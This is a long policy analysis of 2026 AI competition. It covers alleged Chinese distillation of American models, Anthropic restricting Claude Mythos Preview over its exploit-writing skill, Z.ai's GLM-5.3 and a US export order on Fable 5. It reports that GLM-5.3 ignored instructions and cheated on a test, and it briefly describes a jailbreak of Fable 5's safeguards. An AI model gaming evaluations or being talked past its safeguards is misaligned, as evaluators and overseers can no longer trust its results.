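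OpenAI made its own complaint in a memo to a House committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to TechInformed. In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had secretly distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Fable 5 came out in early June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers can have entered only the last weeks of K3's training. They might have helped refine K3, but they can't account for the whole model.

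A joint advisory published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies from Anthropic's February post. It says that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, that the Chinese government probably knows about it, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

The agencies may have strong evidence that they can't publish, but the dates in their account of DeepSeek don't all fit. They list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Most of these, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1. Those later models could have contributed to the updates DeepSeek released later in 2025, but they don't explain how DeepSeek matched o1 in January. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published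 under a licence allowing almost any use.

On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. This doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal method and uses it on its own models, but objects to a barred competitor gaining access under false names.

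Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted may not have been training data. The US agencies say MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their everyday software work.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

None of the accusers has said how many months distillation saves. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part", and the House Homeland Security Committee reached a similar conclusion in a November 2026 report. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported chip controls. If Chinese developers got close to the frontier by copying, their success is not evidence that the controls have failed, and Anthropic makes this argument.

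Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, is more sceptical, and argued in February 2026 that 150,000 exchanges were too few to have mattered much to DeepSeek. A rough calculation supports this for the early part of training. At a guessed average of 5,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post come to 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 185 times as many.

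But small amounts of data can matter in the last stages, when a developer turns a base model into a useful one. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%. The Qwen model presumably had most of the knowledge already and needed to learn how to use it. An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found limits to copying. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the models hardly improved on tests of tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

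Distillation seems to help most when the student model is already strong and the developer knows which skill it wants the model to learn. Both conditions largely applied to Alibaba and Moonshot in 2026. The amount of traffic also suggests that distillation was useful to them, because companies don't usually pay for millions of exchanges a day without benefiting from them.

The best evidence of how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation may come from what happens when distillers can collect far fewer model outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, releases should falter over the following months.

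Better safeguards against distillation may have helped delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a source who said the safeguards were partly responsible for the delay and that Z.ai hoped at the time to finish the model by the end of the year. That would be a delay of a month or two. This is one anonymous account of one model. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

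Later delays will be harder to interpret. New American rules have restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres since 19 November, so a shortage of computing power could also cause delays. Copying from Claude may also fall more than copying overall, since Anthropic warns that distillers can turn to providers with weaker defences.

Good analysis of this subject is lacking, as Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has remarked. On the present evidence, distillation probably saves a strong Chinese developer weeks or a few months on particular skills such as programming. It is unlikely to be the main reason these companies are close behind, because R1 showed that they can develop reasoning by other means, and distillation can't explain their models' new designs and lower running costs.

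### What the bans restrict in practice

The country bans mostly restrict companies that obey them. A start-up in Shanghai that paid OpenAI under its own name lost access in July 2024, and a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access to Claude in September 2025. The large Chinese AI developers, whose progress worries Washington most, continued to get access. The US agencies say that MiniMax was distilling Claude in late 2025, and Alibaba's alleged campaigns took place in the spring and summer of 2026, both after Anthropic had tightened its ban. This resembles Commey's argument that withholding delays those with the fewest alternatives.

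A ban still has some effect on a determined developer, who can't sign a normal contract or count on keeping an account, and must work to stay connected. The ban also gives the provider a clear ground for closing accounts. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. But the written ban did little until Anthropic added ways to enforce it, and those are expensive. Anthropic says it has turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. The safeguards also wrongly flag under 0.1% of honest requests.

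By early December 2026 the US government had left most of this work to the companies. The September advisory recommends that they look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects, and the customer would have no way of knowing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list and has kept releasing models.

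Congress hasn't passed a law against extraction either. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A tougher proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was still pending in mid-November. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress at that time to pass it and also called for Entity List sanctions.

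## Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3

The country bans left most of the world free to buy Anthropic's models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public in every country because it was unusually good at attacking software. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that did almost as well as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests.

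### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities, which are security flaws, and write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's ability to write exploits worried Anthropic more, because it could combine several flaws into a complete attack. They tested it on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. With two hours for each, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

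On 7 April Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. It wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and to try them first on a less capable model. In the meantime it gave selected defenders access under Project Glasswing. The eleven outside partners at launch were Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Glasswing later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

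In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving software makers time to prepare. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at exploiting vulnerabilities, though Schneier may be right about finding them. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In up to six attempts per bug, Mythos Preview took full control of V8 through 21 of them. No other model did so through any of the bugs under the same conditions. The only other model on the scoreboard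 to succeed did so through two, with the help of proprietary software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's makers checked the results. Mythos Preview also carried out an attack that one of those makers, Seunghyun Lee, had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's best-known examples date from before the launch. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Developers had patched all of these by the time Anthropic described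 them.

Most of the other flaws took longer. The table shows how far the work on open-source software had progressed by 22 May, using figures from ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, the Cloud Security Alliance and longform.social.

| Open-source vulnerabilities | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | | 6,202 |
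| Confirmed | 1,726 | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 6% of the flaws they knew about, and 14% of the serious ones. The Cloud Security Alliance also divides the 97 patches by all 10,000 discoveries and gets less than 1%. That figure is too low, because the 10,000 include flaws in partners' own software, but the 97 patches exclude fixes to it. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft write and distribute their own patches and may have been much faster.

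Six weeks is also shorter than the 63-day industry average for fixing a flaw, and maintainers had received some of these reports only recently. But timing didn't fully explain the backlog. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, partly because people were sending them many poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress, which is what Pesoli and colleagues would have predicted.

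Schneier also objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details of what it had found. Publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint it can later use to prove what it knew and when. Outsiders can check those claims once fixes are out, but until then they have to trust Anthropic about how serious the flaws are.

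### The substitutes, closed and open

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Glasswing partners |
| April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | OpenAI's customers |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Approved organisations |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Anyone, as open weights |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Anyone, as open weights |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), announced | Selected security partners first |
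| About 28 August | GLM-5.3, weights published | Anyone |

The first substitute came from an American rival within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI concluded that the recent gains weren't limited to one model family. According to Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it.

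GPT-5.5 was only a partial substitute, though. Epoch AI compared both models with the earlier trend in cyber skill. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests of building exploits and carrying out long attacks. OpenAI could also monitor GPT-5.5's users and block them, so its release is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could run such a model unsupervised.

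By August OpenAI had nearly caught up on exploits too. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The capability had therefore reached a second American company without becoming available to the general public.

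### Why GLM-5.2 was not yet a match

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Some people even compared it with Mythos itself. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cautions that the model's value depends less on such comparisons than on whether it improves a security team's supervised work.

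CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 15 ExploitGym tasks when Mythos Preview succeeded on 157. GLM-5.2 could therefore be very good at finding bugs and still be far behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, the skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found GLM-5.2 strongest on short, well-defined tasks, though it solved three that each required a multi-step exploit.

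Matching Mythos Preview at finding bugs is weaker evidence that a model is a dangerous substitute for it. Knowing that a flaw exists is often enough for a defender to repair it, but an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit. Tests of bug finding have also become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum achievable on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested on ExploitBench could trigger the bugs, but only the recent ones could go further.

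An attacker with a good exploit builder may not need to find flaws, because published patches reveal them and some users are slow to install the patches. ExploitBench tests a similar situation by giving the model both the vulnerable program and the patch.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without starting a new model from scratch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately let it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its skill at building exploits then grew more than Z.ai had intended. These are Z.ai's own results:

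| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 | | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | | 24.4% |

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. KrASIA reported a similar gap on timed exploit tasks. GLM-5.3 completed 105 in one setting and 130 in another, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

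GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54% doesn't show how many working exploits it can build, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. It divides each exploit into 16 steps and reports the average share a model completes. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%, close to Z.ai's figure, yet K3 didn't fully exploit any of the 41 bugs in the joint American and British tests. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, fully exploited 20 on average.

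*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted successful exploits in 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts on the benchmark (12.2%) and 56 of Mythos Preview's (13.7%). With that many attempts, chance alone could easily produce such a small difference. The totals don't show whether the two models exploited the same bugs. Each model presumably made ten attempts at each of the 41 bugs, so it could reach 50 successes by exploiting five bugs every time or 25 bugs twice each.

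Oddly, Z.ai's tests show a wider gap than Anthropic's. One reason is that Z.ai compared its model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, so partial credit and differences in how the two companies ran the tests probably also contribute.

Outside evaluations provide stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on its predecessor than that it matches Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's 17 September assessment, which concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's exploit skill had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model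 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model breaking the rules of a test to get the right answer. A defender would need to supervise such a model closely, and evaluators need to check how it got its scores.

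On this evidence, GLM-5.3 was a close substitute for Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an exploit, but a weaker one at carrying out a long intrusion. That fits the six-to-seven-month lag Barry measured across cyber skills, which is longer than the gap between the two releases.

### Anthropic's interest in the comparison

Anthropic had commercial reasons to warn people about GLM-5.3. It planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Z.ai listed GLM-5.3 at $1.40 and $4.40. Restrictions on open-weight models would protect Anthropic from a much cheaper rival. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also warned about the model in August, has the same interest. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Nvidia's Jensen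 Huang, who wants more American open models. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them.

Publishing the 50-to-56 result could hurt Anthropic commercially, because it shows customers that a much cheaper model has nearly caught up. But the result also supports Anthropic's policy arguments, and Anthropic chose the test and when to publish. The findings from CAISI and Irregular are better evidence of whether GLM-5.3 is dangerous, though neither shows that it equals Mythos Preview.

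Fasano and colleagues concede that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. They object mainly to how Z.ai released it. Evaluators found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model and Z.ai strengthened the safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

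Z.ai's plan resembles Glasswing. Vetted partners got the model first, in controlled settings, and Z.ai admitted that skills useful to defenders also help attackers. It also published the test scores that made the model look dangerous. Anthropic had made this approach familiar four months earlier, so Glasswing likely had some influence. But OpenAI had also used staged release for GPT-2, so Z.ai could have arrived at the idea without Glasswing.

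The announcement was also good publicity. A company advertises its model by saying it is too capable to release immediately, and Z.ai compared its result with that of a famous restricted model. Its co-founder Tang Jie presented GLM-5.3 as ready for cyber defence. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model.

Two weeks is enough time to test a model but far too little to repair much software with it. Z.ai's protections included systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these don't cover a copy running on someone else's computer. The delay looks like a sincere but limited safety review that Z.ai also found useful for marketing. Outsiders could judge how thorough the review was if Z.ai published what its partners found and what it changed as a result. It would be stronger evidence of serious review if Z.ai held a model back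 for longer because it failed one.

### What the months of restriction achieved

For about 143 days, from 7 April to about 28 August, people without access to a closed model had no publicly available way to build exploits at this level. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected such models to become widely available in six to twelve months, but it took just over three.

The head start was barely long enough for typical software. Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply about 133 days from the start of a search with Mythos Preview until users have installed the patch. On those averages, if a defender started more than ten days after the launch, users would not have finished installing the patch before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Some partners had a few extra weeks because Anthropic gave them the model before the announcement, while organisations that joined later had less time.

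So Glasswing probably protected a good deal of software at companies that can patch quickly, and much less of the open-source software that volunteers maintain. The May figures alone aren't enough to tell how much, because they cover only what maintainers had fixed a third of the way through the head start, when many reports were new. It would be more useful to know how many flaws maintainers had patched by late August, and how many users had installed those patches.

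It is harder to say whether the restriction prevented attacks. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert's finding that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights became available. But an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai. The lack of known attacks may also mean that attackers need time to learn to use the model, or that building exploits was never their main obstacle.

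Later that month, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". Some were in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and reconsidered his earlier confidence in open models. But disclosures often mean that defenders have succeeded, and he thought the strain on security teams could mean they were doing their job. A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed, though Lambert noted that such thefts had long been common. To link any of this to GLM-5.3, investigators would have to show which model was used by the attackers or by the people who found the vulnerabilities.

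Researchers could answer part of the question by running GLM-5.3 on the software as it was in April and counting how many of the flaws Glasswing found it can also find and exploit. If it finds most of them, the patches fixed flaws that attackers could soon have used. If it finds few, the two models are less alike than their exploit totals suggest, and the patches did less to protect users from GLM-5.3.

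The restriction also probably did not cause Z.ai to build its substitute. Z.ai had released a series of models for programmers, and much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from the same kind of training. The fame of Mythos gave Z.ai a rival to measure itself against, but Z.ai would probably have released GLM-5.3 anyway. Withholding Mythos Preview made it harder to distil, but Z.ai could still collect answers from GPT-5.5, as American agencies say it did.

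Anthropic has since widened access for defenders without opening it to everyone. On 6 October, a week after its analysis of GLM-5.3, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members to one called Specialized Access. Applicants can get less filtering and newer models, including Mythos 5.1. A defender who doesn't qualify can download GLM-5.3, but even at one byte per weight, running it takes about ten 80-gigabyte chips, the same kind that Llama 3.1 405B needed.

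## The US order that shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but three days after it released its next two models in June 2026, the US government ordered it to bar all foreigners from using them. As a result, nobody could use the public one, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. Gomes and others argue that restrictions like this push people towards open-weight models. The shutdown is a better test of that claim than most, because it began and ended on known dates and removed a model without changing the price of the alternatives.

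### The order and Anthropic's reply

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, had filters that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

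Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first American export control on specific AI models. Unlike the abandoned January 2025 rule on weights, it covered hosted access. It also restricted access by nationality, which is harder to enforce than a country ban because an internet address can indicate a user's location but not their citizenship.

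The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that the White House was worried about China getting access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the supposed link to China is based on anonymous sources.

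Anthropic replied with what Kapoor and colleagues would call a marginal-risk argument. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written an exploit for one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

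If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took away a capability that anyone could already get by downloading an open-weight model. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the jailbreak down, but it named the models it had tested, which makes the claim easier to check. But the argument applies only to what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic said nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked all of the model's hacking skill. Such a jailbreak would have been much more serious, because no open-weight model came near that level until GLM-5.3 in August.

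The order also cut off defenders, including Glasswing members in Japan and South Korea. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign partners were still waiting for it at the end of the month.

### The return of Fable 5

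The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models.

Users got a more restricted model than the one they had lost. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless coding and debugging requests, which went to Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra to use it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July after complaints. Customers who didn't return to Fable 5 may therefore have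 been put off by the filter or the extra charge rather than by the risk of another order.

### Most of Fable's early users stayed with Claude

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about individual users. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown. Claude Code can label each pull request, a proposed change to a software project, with the model that helped write it. Before the shutdown, 82.3% of these developers' Claude pull requests were labeled Fable 5. During the shutdown, 74.6% were labeled Opus 4.8. In the first two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% were labeled Fable 5, so most of their Claude work stayed on other Claude models.

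These percentages leave out work done with other companies' models, so some of the developers may also have tried GLM-5.2. The developers didn't work less without Fable 5. They each opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the shutdown, including those made without Claude, compared with 4.8 before the launch.

Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to +4.3), which could easily be due to chance. Acceptance is a crude measure, because in a sample of the changes, developers accepted 95% themselves. Still, Opus 4.8, which came from the same company, seems to have been a good enough substitute for most everyday programming that these users had little reason to look for a Chinese model.

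### What changed on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) concluded from OpenRouter's daily data that Z.ai had taken Anthropic's customers. The table shows each developer's share of traffic.

| Developer | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, launch and order | 16–22 June, shut off | 23–29 June, shut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
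| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share of traffic fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but the peak came in the week when people were trying out Fable 5. The share fell only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Over that period, Anthropic's traffic grew from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion, because total traffic rose by about a third.

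The weekly shares also overstate Z.ai's gain. They seem to cover only the most-used models and so leave out the older GLM-5.1, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the daily figures. That was nearly 2% of the traffic, so Z.ai's share rose from about 2% to 7%. Much of the added traffic had probably gone to other Chinese developers before. DeepSeek's share fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the combined share of the five Chinese developers in the table was 67% before Fable 5 came out and 66% in the last week of the shutdown.

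The timing also suggests that the order didn't cause the rise in Z.ai's traffic. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June, the day after the order, but customers couldn't use it through an API until 16 June. During the three days when Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 wasn't yet on OpenRouter, Z.ai's traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday was also below the usual level. Traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday, when the API opened, and 600 billion on Wednesday.

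### Why GLM-5.2 might have grown anyway

Willison notes that when GLM-5.2 came out, it led the next open-weight models by seven points on the Intelligence Index. It also cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, so it would have attracted customers even without the order.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because it came out on 16 July, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Vercel, a cloud company that runs a service similar to OpenRouter, ranks models by the number of tokens they process. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) ranks GLM-5.2 11th in the last week of June, about two weeks after its release. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 eighth about two weeks after its release. Use of a strong open-weight model could evidently grow that fast without a shutdown.

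Chinese models had also been ahead on OpenRouter for months, with 61% of its traffic in February, according to Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, which presents the restrictions as speeding up the shift. But in the table above, they already had only 33% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so the shutdown can account for three or four points at most.

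American companies on OpenRouter used Chinese models more after the order. Quartz (2026) put the models' highest weekly share at 46% in early July, and Fortune (2026) reported a record 58% by the middle of the month. Fable 5 was available again by then, so these customers weren't switching because they had lost it. Some may have feared another shutdown, but Fortune attributes the rise to price and performance. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

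### Share prices and stated intentions

Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on 15 June, the first trading day after the order, as Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Investors were reacting to the new model as well as the order, and share prices reflect expected sales, which may never come. Z.ai encouraged those expectations by posting that frontier intelligence shouldn't be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

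Several customers said the shutdown had changed their minds. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded the music start-up Stems Labs, told the news agency AFP that it had helped convince him that open-source alternatives deserved more consideration. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States. However, neither man reported that anyone had switched.

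The alternative also needn't be Chinese. Triolo mentioned Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere alongside Chinese developers. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage, wanted his country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American closed developer, for help with cybersecurity.

### Whether one shutdown damages trust in every American model

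The order could do lasting damage regardless of what Fable's users did in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when Washington shows it can remove a model overnight, other governments and foreign businesses learn that relying on American AI is a risk. Moving to another American company doesn't remove that risk, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, was more cautious in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, predicting that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

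Graylin and Rosenwasser's examples are weak evidence for this. They describe three launches as responses to the order: GLM-5.2; an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen; and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The first two appeared within two days of the order, so their developers must have largely finished them beforehand. The order could have changed how the developers advertised the models and perhaps when they released them.

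Spending data from Vercel and the payments company Ramp suggest that business customers kept paying Anthropic. Ramp's figures for April and January come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and Fortune (2026), respectively. The rest come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

| Measure | Before the order | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel | 65% (May) | 61% | 65% |
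| Open-weight developers' share of spending on Vercel | Under 4% (April) | Under 4% | 8.6% |
| Open-weight developers' share of tokens on Vercel | 11% (April) | 29% | 36% |
| US businesses that pay Anthropic | 34.4% (April) | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering open models | 4.5% (January) | 5.9% | 6.1% |

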